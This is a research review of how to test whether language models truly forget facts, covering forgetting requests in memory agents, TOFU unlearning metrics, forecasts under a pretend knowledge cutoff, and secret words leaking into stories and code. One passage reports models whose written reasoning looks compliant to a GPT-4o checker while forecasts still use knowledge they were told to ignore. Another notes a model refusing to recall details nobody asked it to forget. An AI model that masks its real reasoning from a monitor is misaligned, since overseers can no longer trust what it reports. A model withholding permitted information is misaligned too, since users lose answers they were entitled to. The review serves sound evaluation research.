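A model can score low on a chained question because it forgot a fact or because it could never have answered the question. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design to separate these two cases, though the facts in its benchmark are in stored conversation rather than in the model's weights.

The researchers wrote 50 long dialogues in which an invented user mentions personal details and later asks the assistant to forget some of them, 135 requests in all. Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. They asked the system the same question after each version. The system gets no credit for failing to recall a detail after the request if it also can't recall it after the control dialogue.

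They tested six memory systems, which save parts of a conversation and retrieve them later, and a setup in which the model has the whole transcript in its prompt. Nothing disappears from the transcript, so this setup depends entirely on the model following the instruction to forget. The table shows the setup's results with two models from 2026.

| Whole transcript in the prompt | GPT-5.6-Luna (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) |
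|---|---|---|
| Recalled the detail when nobody had asked it to forget | 84.4 | 75.0 |
| Handled a direct question correctly after the request | 26.8 | 53.6 |
| Withheld the detail from a multi-hop question | 33.5 | 37.4 |
| Withheld the detail when told to ignore earlier requests to forget | 9.7 | 25.2 |
| Still recalled unrelated details | 73.3 | 46.0 |

The multi-hop questions require the assistant to combine its notes, for example to work out what someone studied from their degree and university. They were not especially effective at drawing out details, and telling the assistant to disregard earlier requests to forget worked better with both models.

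Under the paired scoring, a model earns credit on a multi-hop question only if it revealed the detail in the control version and didn't reveal it after the request to forget. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 33.5%, but its leak rate may be lower than 66.5%, because it may not have revealed the detail in either version of some questions.

DeepSeek withheld more and refused more. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed on unrelated details, it replied that it didn't have the information, although nobody had asked it to forget those details.

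Thirteen of the requests concern a conclusion that the user never stated. For example, a user asks the assistant to forget how long they have lived in their current home, which the assistant could work out from their address and move-in date. Xie and colleagues accept either deleting the underlying facts or keeping them and refusing to draw the conclusion. A plain instruction can only do the second, so the model has to detect the forbidden inference each time a question requires it.

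The memory systems did no better overall. To pass on a request, a system had to answer every question about it correctly and also recall three unrelated details. None passed on more than two of the 135 requests. Several stored the request to forget as another piece of conversation and left the original detail in place. These failures concern the software around the model, so they are weak evidence about facts in its weights.

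For those facts, researchers can use a similar safeguard and keep only questions that the original model can answer, as Jin and colleagues did. That doesn't remove lucky guesses such as "Europe" for Castres Olympique. To catch those, researchers would need questions with answers that are hard to guess, or a model that had never learned the fact for comparison.

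## Comparison with models that really do not know

A model that has never learned a fact will usually guess. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's invented authors, leaving out the 20 authors to be forgotten. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training. None had been trained on the fact that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, but they made similar guesses. For example, the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" had probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18% in the three copies.

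Unlearned models behaved differently. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives", and after NPO it produced rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. After DPO, its most probable reply was a refusal, but this was only about five times as probable as a sentence with the right answer.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU*, which introduced the benchmark, that a model can decline every question about a person while still holding the information. Wrong answers, like those on the multiple-choice tests, are no better as evidence that a model has forgotten. A model that never learned the facts is a better standard for comparison. Researchers can train such a model, as with TOFU, or ask an existing model about events after its training data ends.

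### Forecasts with a pretend cutoff

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, then tested them on 477 yes-or-no questions about later events. The questions came from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, and 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff.

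On the earlier questions, the models were told to forecast as if they did not know the outcome, which Li and colleagues call simulated ignorance. On the later questions, the models really did not know the outcome (true ignorance). If the instruction works, the forecasts should be about equally good on both sets.

They measured quality with the Brier score, which is (p − y)² for a forecast probability p, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 45% chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. The ceasefire happened, so the score was (0.45 − 1)² ≈ 0.30. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers then calculated

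gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions,

with the instruction in place for both sets. The instruction closed 48% of the gap that existed without it and left 52%. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that models find heavily reported events, such as elections, harder to suppress.

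The 52% is not the share of knowledge that survived, because even a faint memory can improve a Brier score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this effect. Suppose a forecast made without any memory of the outcome would be 50%, and a faint memory pulls it halfway to certainty, to 75%. If the event happened, the score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which is three-quarters of the gain from knowing the outcome. In general, a forecast that moves a fraction w of the way to the truth gets w(2 − w) of the possible gain.

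Reasoning models had larger gaps than the other models, at 0.086 against 0.064. When the models had to write out their reasoning before the forecast, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet the written reasoning appeared to comply with the instruction, as GPT-4o found no reference to anything after the cutoff in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the others'. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36.

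Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing Turkey and Hungary's ratification of the application. Other cases were harder to judge. When asked about a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a starting estimate of 10–20% based on past wars, then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. A memory of the outcome may have lowered the forecast, but a careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have made the same adjustment.

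Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, teaches models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the memorised outcome, but they didn't test this. Their comparison is also unreliable, because the "non-reasoning" group includes two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released as reasoning models. With only three models in one group and six in the other, a difference of about 0.02 could easily come from another factor, such as how much each model had memorised.

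### Are the later questions just harder?

The gap might exist because the later questions were harder to forecast, not because of leakage. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. These questions fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which they give as January 2025 (and as December 2024 elsewhere).

| Brier score with the instruction | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
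|---|---|---|
| Late-2024 questions | 0.204 (had not seen the outcomes) | 0.136 (had seen the outcomes) |
| Questions later than both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek did much better on the late-2024 questions, even though it did slightly worse on questions whose outcome neither model could know. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because both models answered the same questions.

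Human forecasters on Metaculus also found the two main sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but the 0.13 appears to come from models that were not given the instruction. Their other results imply that models given the instruction had an average gap of about 0.07, still around six times the human one.

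Some doubt remains about the cause. DeepSeek's training data ran later, so it also included more background news from late 2024, which could have improved the model's forecasts without any memory of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie show that this effect can be large. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of those questions, by as much as 0.061 on a Brier-based score. That is close to the 0.068 difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor a margin of error for that difference.

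This objection is serious for a test of forecasting skill but matters less for a test of instructed forgetting. The instruction excluded everything after January 1, 2023, so a model that used background news from late 2024 had disobeyed it anyway. The objection mostly casts doubt on which information leaked.

Another weakness of the main gap is that its ideal value may be somewhat above zero. A model that perfectly obeyed the instruction would have to forecast events of 2023 from a few months away and events of 2025 from more than two years away, and it would probably do worse on the later ones. The human scores can't be used to check this, because people could read current news for both sets. The comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 avoids the problem because it uses the same questions for both models.

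Li and colleagues also found that scores worsened sharply at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Zhang and Stadie recommend this kind of evidence because useful background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. But Li and colleagues compared whole quarters, so gradual fading could account for part of the change. When Zhang and Stadie tested leading models, they found a clear sign of leakage at the cutoff in one case and no significant leakage there in five models that had looked suspicious on a simple before-and-after comparison. They caution that a small jump doesn't rule out larger leakage, since an outcome may be nearly certain before a question formally resolves.

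Overall, the evidence that models used knowledge they had been told to ignore is fairly strong. The figure of 52% is much less certain.

A cleaner comparison would use a model trained only on text from before the cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built chat models this way in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with one model for each yearly cutoff. Such models are small, and their training text can contain later additions. For example, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that writes "Digitized by Google".

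### Why reasoning models did better on the Tokyo question

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models did far better than others on counterfactual questions, such as when someone in 2018 would have expected the Tokyo Olympics. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse at simulating ignorance. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1 among their reasoning models, but differences between the tasks probably explain the different results.

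The Tokyo question has a definite answer under the cutoff, and knowing what happened helps a model identify what to ignore. In a forecast, though, the model has to estimate how likely an event would have seemed to someone who didn't know the outcome, and reasoning about dates doesn't give it that probability.

The scoring also differs. The Tokyo test gives full credit when the model changes its answer. A model that lowers its forecast for an event that happened from 99% to 85% has changed its answer, but it still gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.02. If it overcorrects to 20%, it scores 0.64. Overcorrection makes the gap smaller, even though knowledge of the outcome shaped the forecast. A gap of zero could therefore mean that leaks on some questions were offset by overcorrection on others.

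*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes instead that prompted cutoffs fail because models can't reliably tell when a fact became knowable. Training may help. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to use only evidence from before a given date, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on predictions about stocks, salaries and court cases. The model keeps its later knowledge, so this method lies between an instruction and unlearning. A forecast can draw on later knowledge even when the model's reasoning respects the cutoff, so it would be useful to compare the trained model's forecasts with those of a model that had never seen the later text.

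### TOFU's test after weight-level unlearning

Li and colleagues tested only prompts. For weight-level methods, researchers can use TOFU's "forget quality", the measure that Lizzo and Heck applied to other languages. Maini and colleagues designed it to compare an unlearned model with one never trained on the authors to forget. For each question about those authors, the test uses a reworded correct answer and several false ones. A correct answer might be that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and a false one that she writes romance. The truth ratio is

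R = average probability of the false answers ÷ probability of the correct answer,

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. An ignorant model's ratio should often be near 1, but some false answers simply sound more plausible than others, so the test needs a real ignorant model for comparison.

Researchers calculate R on every question for both models and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each threshold, they find the share of each model's ratios that fall below it. The distance D is the largest difference between those shares across all thresholds. The p-value, calculated from D, is the chance of a distance at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

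A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference from the ignorant model, and researchers often treat anything above 0.05 as a pass. It isn't the probability that the model has forgotten, and it doesn't measure how much knowledge is left. It also depends heavily on the number of questions, n. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²).

A distance of D = 0.25 gives a p of about 0.16 for the 40 questions on two authors, which passes easily, but about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the 400 questions on 20 authors, which fails by a wide margin.

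Maini and colleagues tested four methods that change a model's weights, but did not test instructions to forget. With two authors to forget, none of their unlearned Llama-2-7B models had a p-value above 0.01 when compared with a model that had never learned about those authors. Some models did better with more authors to forget, but those models were unusable for other questions.

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include an instruction to forget. The table gives the paper's p-values for Llama-2-7B and the distances these imply under the formula above. The last column is a combined score for knowledge the model should keep. The paper's own system, also called GUARD, leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to detect questions about the forgotten authors, then blocks words from the stored answer as the model writes.

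| Llama-2-7B | p, 2 authors | D, 2 authors | p, 20 authors | D, 20 authors | Knowledge to keep, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.57 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Instruction | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.007 | 0.38 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rejection tuning plus facts to keep | 0.003 | 0.40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| DPO plus facts to keep | 0.007 | 0.38 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 | 0 |
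| NPO plus facts to keep | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| GUARD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 0.62 |

No method passes when the model has to forget 20 authors. NPO comes closest, but it erases nearly all the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. When the model has to forget only 10 authors, NPO passes with a p-value of 0.18, but the score for the knowledge it should keep falls by half.

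The instruction to forget 20 authors left the model about as far from real ignorance as it was before, even though the ROUGE-L recall of its answers fell from 93 to 47, close to the 41 of the model never trained on those authors. The instruction changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the probabilities the model assigned to different answers, as Liu and colleagues also found.

However, this instruction was weak. The model was told that the question involves sensitive content and that it should withhold related knowledge or say that it lacks information, but it was not given any authors' names. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the instructed model still answered "civil engineer". Its score on the knowledge it should keep matches the original model's to four decimal places, so Deng and colleagues probably measured that score without the instruction.

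The instruction did better on one newer model, Falcon3-7B-Instruct. With two authors to forget, the p-value was 0.097, higher than with any weight-level method or GUARD. But this p-value corresponds to a distance of about 0.28, which passes only because there are so few questions (40). On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the p-value was the same with and without the instruction.

Deng and colleagues also tested a filter that replaced every answer about the forgotten authors with "I'm not sure." The filter let no facts through, but with 20 authors its p-value was 1 × 10⁻²², lower than with no unlearning, so by this test the filter made the model look less like one that does not know the facts.

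The test can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two authors. Its score improved from −20.7 to −5.0 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match with the model that does not know them. But it still recited the original answer about one author's parents word for word. The test used reworded answers, and with the original wording the score was −31.1. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved this measure to an appendix because it was so sensitive and often gave very low values.

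Cho and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned model's answers with those of the ignorant one. They sample 100 answers per question from each model and measure how improbable those answers are under the other. None of the five weight-level methods they tried produced a model that matched the ignorant one nearly as closely as two ignorant models match each other, and gradient ascent moved the unlearned model further from the ignorant one as training continued.

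Thaker and colleagues object that such comparisons may be too strict for a model behind a company's interface, because users don't have a copy that never learned the material to compare it with. That is a reasonable point about ordinary users, but Cho and colleagues note, from their tests on image generators, that unusual behaviour on a single subject can reveal what a model was made to forget. Similarly, if a chatbot guesses freely about most obscure authors but refuses to discuss one of them, the refusal can reveal that it was made to forget that author.

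## Requests for stories, code and other formats

Most of the probes described so far have one right answer, which a model can give, refuse or get wrong, but a request for a story has none. Knowledge the model is supposed to have forgotten can influence any of the story's many details, such as its setting, names and plot. Suppose a model told to forget Stephen King writes a ghost story about a caretaker in a snowbound hotel. The plot is close to that of *The Shining*, but a judge looking for facts about King would find no leak because the story states none. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, since hotels and snow are common in ghost stories. One story isn't enough to tell, so researchers have to compare many.

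### A secret word in the prompt

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word such as "violin" or "patience" in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. In a harder version, it read one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word.

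| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word (%) | Right story picked, writer told to avoid all associations (%) | Exact word guessed, writer told not to reveal it (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
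| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

No story contained its secret word, but readers matched stories to their words well above chance for five of the seven models. Some hints were barely disguised. Sonnet, given "violin", wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and Opus, given "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

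Most of these percentages come from 420 comparisons, which are weaker evidence than 420 independent ones would be. They pair only 15 stories per model in every possible way, so one odd story affects 56 of them. I would therefore read little into the scores of Gemini and GPT-5.4, which are slightly below 50%. Holtzman and West think GPT-5.4 was steering its stories away from its secrets, but when DeepSeek read the same stories, it was right exactly half the time. The high scores are more reliable, because the four models that had leaked most still scored between 60% and 70% with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list.

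### Writing away from the word

The middle column of the table gives the scores when the prompt told the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. Most fell far below 50%, because the reader usually chose a story whose writer had no reason to avoid the secret over one that carefully avoided it. When told to hide "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and speeds down a highway. Someone who knew that the reader tended to choose wrongly could reverse its choices and be right 70% to 91% of the time for every model except DeepSeek.

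Sonnet's stories are the clearest example. When told to avoid all associations with the secret, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, unless the secret was "lighthouse". In that case, it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

The stronger instruction still helped, reducing exact guesses from 45 out of 210 to 2. When Holtzman and West also told readers to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding, only Opus and Grok scored above chance. The remaining danger comes mostly from someone who already suspects what the operator is hiding, or who can collect many stories from the same model.

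An answer from a model instructed to forget can reveal no facts and still be obviously feigned. Thaker and colleagues present one such answer as an example of successful forgetting of Harry Potter. In it, Llama-2-7B denies having heard of a time-travel device but adds stage directions such as "*blinks innocently*" and "*giggles nervously*".

### Short jokes, essays and decoys

Short jokes did not leak. Several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, and Opus used one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Jokes with a long setup leaked for some models, with scores of about 70% for Sonnet and DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked, at 71%. Its choice of subject revealed the secret, for instance live music when the secret was "violin". Length alone therefore doesn't explain the leaks; the model also needs room to choose what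 it writes about.

Leakage was higher in larger models. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed none, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Leakage in Gemma 3 rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to more than 80% at 12 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to the system prompt and write more varied stories. But they usually had each model read its own stories, and if they did so here, part of the increase may come from larger models being better at matching stories to secrets. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

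Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second, unrelated word to help it avoid thinking about the secret. With Llama, the score for the real secret dropped to 51%, while readers detected the decoy 71% of the time. With DeepSeek and Opus, the real secret became 16 to 19 points harder to detect. With Sonnet, the decoy didn't help. In 75 attempts to name the word, readers found the secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one idea at a time. But with so few hits, chance alone would produce only one or two overlaps.

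In all these experiments the secret was in the prompt, which limits what they can show about forgetting. The model didn't have to recall anything about violins that it had been told to forget, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge a model reveals from its weights. The experiments do show what can happen when an operator names a forbidden thing, which is relevant because an instruction to forget Stephen King has to name or describe him.

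### Does naming the target make it more likely to appear?

In Holtzman and West's tests, mentioning the word caused the leak, and forbidding it removed part of the leak for every model but Opus. To separate the two effects, they gave five models a prompt that said only "Your word is" and the word, with no request for secrecy. Readers picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five. Forbidding the word lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet and by far more for GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78% with or without the ban.

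Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked at one-word answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with and without an order not to use the expected word. Let P₀ be the probability of that word without the order. The chance that the model used it anyway was roughly

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀)),

which is about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have chosen and 45% for one it was certain to choose. In 27% of the cases where the order failed, the forbidden word had become more likely than before. This also happened in 13% of the cases where the order worked. Putting the two groups together, the order backfired on about one prompt in six, although the model often still avoided the word.

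Rana recommends wording that doesn't name the target, such as "Do not mention any cities", but did not test it. An operator who wants a model to forget Stephen King could tell it not to discuss horror writers. The model may then avoid his name, but it will also withhold neighbour knowledge that the operator wanted to keep.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a similar rebound in most of nine open models, though gpt-oss-20b showed little or none. They told each model not to mention something, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, especially when that text was about a related subject. But models also tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their input, and some of the nine, such as GPT-2, were not trained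 to follow instructions. "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower" probably affects GPT-2 much as any other mention of the Eiffel Tower would. The experiment has no condition that names the word without forbidding it, so it can't show that the ban itself caused the rebound.

Naming forbidden words in the prompt can also work well. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related ones. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34% of cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and on 91.2% when it did. Software that blocked the words during generation raised this to 98.5%. When the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the forbidden words without listing them in the prompt, it followed the rules on only 55.7% of cards.

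The number of alternatives available to the model could reconcile these results. A Taboo player can describe a violin in many ways but can name the capital of France in only one. A direct question about a forgotten person is more like the question about France, except that the model can also refuse. The Taboo scores count only forbidden words and their relatives, so a story that often mentions bows and strings would pass. When a question names nobody, naming the target in the instruction to forget may also give the model a hint, as seems to have happened in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

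### Unlearned in one format, tested in another

An unlearned model avoids this side effect because its prompt contains no forbidden name. However, it forgets less reliably when a request takes a different form from its training text. In RWKU, for example, rejection tuning worked much better on direct questions than on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

A likely reason unlearning can fail when the format changes is that it lowers the probability of particular tokens, which a different kind of question may not need. The benchmark in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) targets this problem. To test whether a model has forgotten Stephen King, it uses ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, and questions the model has to answer one character at a time. Training a model not to produce the token "King" doesn't train it to avoid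 spelling the name with the separate tokens K, i, n and g.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that format matters for scientific claims as well. Unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning and far fewer on other questions about material they should have forgotten. They forgot most on true-or-false questions and on questions that pair an assertion with a reason, and less on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Guessing would instead produce more errors on multiple-choice questions with four options (three-quarters wrong) than on true-or-false questions (half wrong). On fill-in-the-blank questions, the models kept more of the claims they should have forgotten than in other formats, and their answers about material they should have kept also worsened most.

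In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B forget 10 of TOFU's invented authors, then tested it with fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and odd-one-out questions, in which the model picks the item that doesn't belong. One method, TRU, trains the model to reason its way to a refusal. The team's own method, NSRU, trains it to give a safe reply and limits weight changes to directions that have little effect on the facts it should keep.

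| Method | Probability of the right word in a blank, authors to forget (%) | Same, authors to keep (%) | Odd one out, authors to forget (%) | Multiple choice, authors to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | about 0 | 33 | 26.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | about 0 | 35 | 26.4 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 1.7 | 25 | 39.4 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.6 | 28 | 23.9 |
| TRU | 0 | 6.1 | 25 | 33.9 |
| NSRU | 0.001 | 8.8 | 21 | 55.8 |

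Little forgotten knowledge came back in these formats. The two highest odd-one-out scores came from models that scored zero for general usefulness, so differences of this size probably don't reflect knowledge. The fill-in-the-blank results are hard to interpret because the probabilities were low even for authors the model should remember. With NPO, the right word was still about 30% as likely for a forgotten author as for a remembered one, and with RMU about 24%.

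The change of format seems to have hurt the models more on the facts they should have kept. NSRU's answers to ordinary questions about those authors had a ROUGE-L recall of 96, but it got only 55.8% of the multiple-choice questions right. Ju and colleagues give no figures for the original model in these formats, so we can't work out a remaining share. The original model had learned about the authors from questions and answers, so it may never have been good at filling in blanks or multiple choice.

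The scoring method also affects the results. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models on multiple-choice questions, the models regained their original accuracy if scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not if scored by the probabilities of the written-out options.

### Asking for code

The closest test of a code request comes from *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Zhao and colleagues trained three models to stop revealing 20 well-known algorithms, using only questions about the concepts. After training, the models revealed nothing about the algorithms in their answers to at least 90% of test questions on average. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the same algorithms without naming them. The models could run code and revise failed attempts, and a solution counted only if it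 passed a set of tests within a time limit.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (%) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (%) | Gemma 4 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (stretch of a list with the largest sum) | 96.1 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| Huffman (compact codes for data) | 93.8 | 0.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra (shortest path) | 55.5 | 8.6 | 88.3 |
| Moore (majority vote) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
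| Average of all 20 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |

A model can thus decline to explain Dijkstra's algorithm and then write it. Revealing a fact such as King's pen name would be a clear leak because nobody can work it out from first principles, but a capable programmer can work out an algorithm. The study was designed to test whether models could too. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easier, but none recovered any of the six hardest. That pattern fits reinvention, though models may also remember simple algorithms better. Since a recovered algorithm could be either reinvented or remembered, Zhao and colleagues treat the scores as a rough upper limit on reinvention, and they are also an upper limit on leakage.

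Zhao and colleagues also tried a lighter kind of forgetting, using software to stop the original model from writing words connected with the algorithm's name, without changing its weights. Recovery rates dropped by 19% to 39%, even though the problem still didn't name the algorithm. Apparently the models often solve such a problem by first recalling the algorithm's name. An instruction to forget Dijkstra's algorithm might also interrupt this step, but they did not test one.

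Libraries of ready-made functions change, and models keep suggesting functions that programmers should no longer use. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested two fixes. Adding a prompt that told the model which replacement to use wasn't effective or accurate enough, partly because models struggled to use the new function correctly. Software that swapped in the new function and let the model continue from there fixed more than 85% of cases with every open model tested.

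In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight weight-level methods on three small code models, using the same 145 pairs of old and new functions. Gradient difference gave the best balance. DPO and NPO preserved more of the models' other behaviour but caused less forgetting, and functions that had become outdated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove. The paper did not test an instruction to forget. Neither did *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own way of suppressing memorised programs with 14 others.

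### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares an instructed model with an unlearned model when both are asked for the same forgotten facts as code, a table or fiction. Outdated functions would be the easiest to test first, since the pairs of functions and the code to complete already exist. Researchers would add an instruction that names the old function but not its replacement. They should also sample the original model again, because Liu, He and colleagues kept a piece of code if the old function appeared in any of five attempts. A function that appears once in five attempts will be missing from most new attempts even if the model has forgotten nothing.

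Published averages may already include some results on fiction. The 300 Harry Potter prompts in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) include requests for stories, such as one about a boy who lives in a cupboard under the stairs and discovers he has magical powers. Thaker and colleagues ran the same prompts with an instruction and with fine-tuning, so someone could score the stories separately. The cupboard prompt already contains much of the plot, though, so only details it leaves out, such as the name of the school, would count as leaks.

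TOFU would allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. *Cascade* (2026) already rewords each of the 400 questions about 20 authors in several ways without changing the answer, using up to three templates for each kind of rewording. Three more templates could ask for a Python dictionary with a field for the father's occupation, and three others for a scene in which a librarian introduces the author to a visitor. These six templates would produce 2,400 answers per model. The original model has to answer them too, because it may not be able to put the facts in a dictionary even before unlearning.

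Researchers could adapt the two-story test to detect whether a secret in a model's weights influences a story that never states it. They would ask the model for a story about an unnamed Taiwanese writer of leadership books, then have a reader of the story choose between Hsiao Yun-Hwa's actual TOFU profile and an invented one. Repeating the test with a model that had never learned about her would show how often readers pick the right profile by chance.

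## Evidence from inside the model

When a model instructed to forget replies that it isn't familiar with Stephen King's pen name, it may have worked out "Richard Bachman" and withheld it, or the instruction may have prevented it from working out the name. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the numbers the model computes while producing the reply.

### Reading a provisional answer

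A model processes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in most of the models below. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the probability the model gives that token of coming next.

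The logit lens carries out this last step early. Researchers take the hidden state after, say, layer 20, skip the remaining layers and convert it as if it were finished:

provisional probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state after layer ℓ, norm rescales it, W contains the stored lists for all tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability at layer 20 but a refusal has the highest probability at the end, the layers in between changed the answer.

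This method assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. Early layers often don't, so a fact can be present where the lens can't read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a "Jacobian lens", which measures how a small change at each layer affects the output, averaged over a thousand texts. A word can also be readable without affecting the reply. To show that a readable word affects the reply, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

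### A model trained to say "forgot"

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2025), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned three models to obey requests in the prompt to forget something. Special markers enclose a word, such as "Paris", and a question follows. If the marked word is the answer, the model should reply "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan" and the question is where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model should still answer "Paris". The training used questions about real authors, and the tests used other questions about authors and some about general facts.

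| Model | Authors: said "forgot" when it should (%) | Authors: answered correctly when it should (%) | General facts: said "forgot" when it should (%) | General facts: answered correctly when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85 | 80 | 92 | 43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100 | 80 | 90 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 75 | 46 | 74 |

All the scores on authors are multiples of five, so they may come from only 20 questions of each kind.

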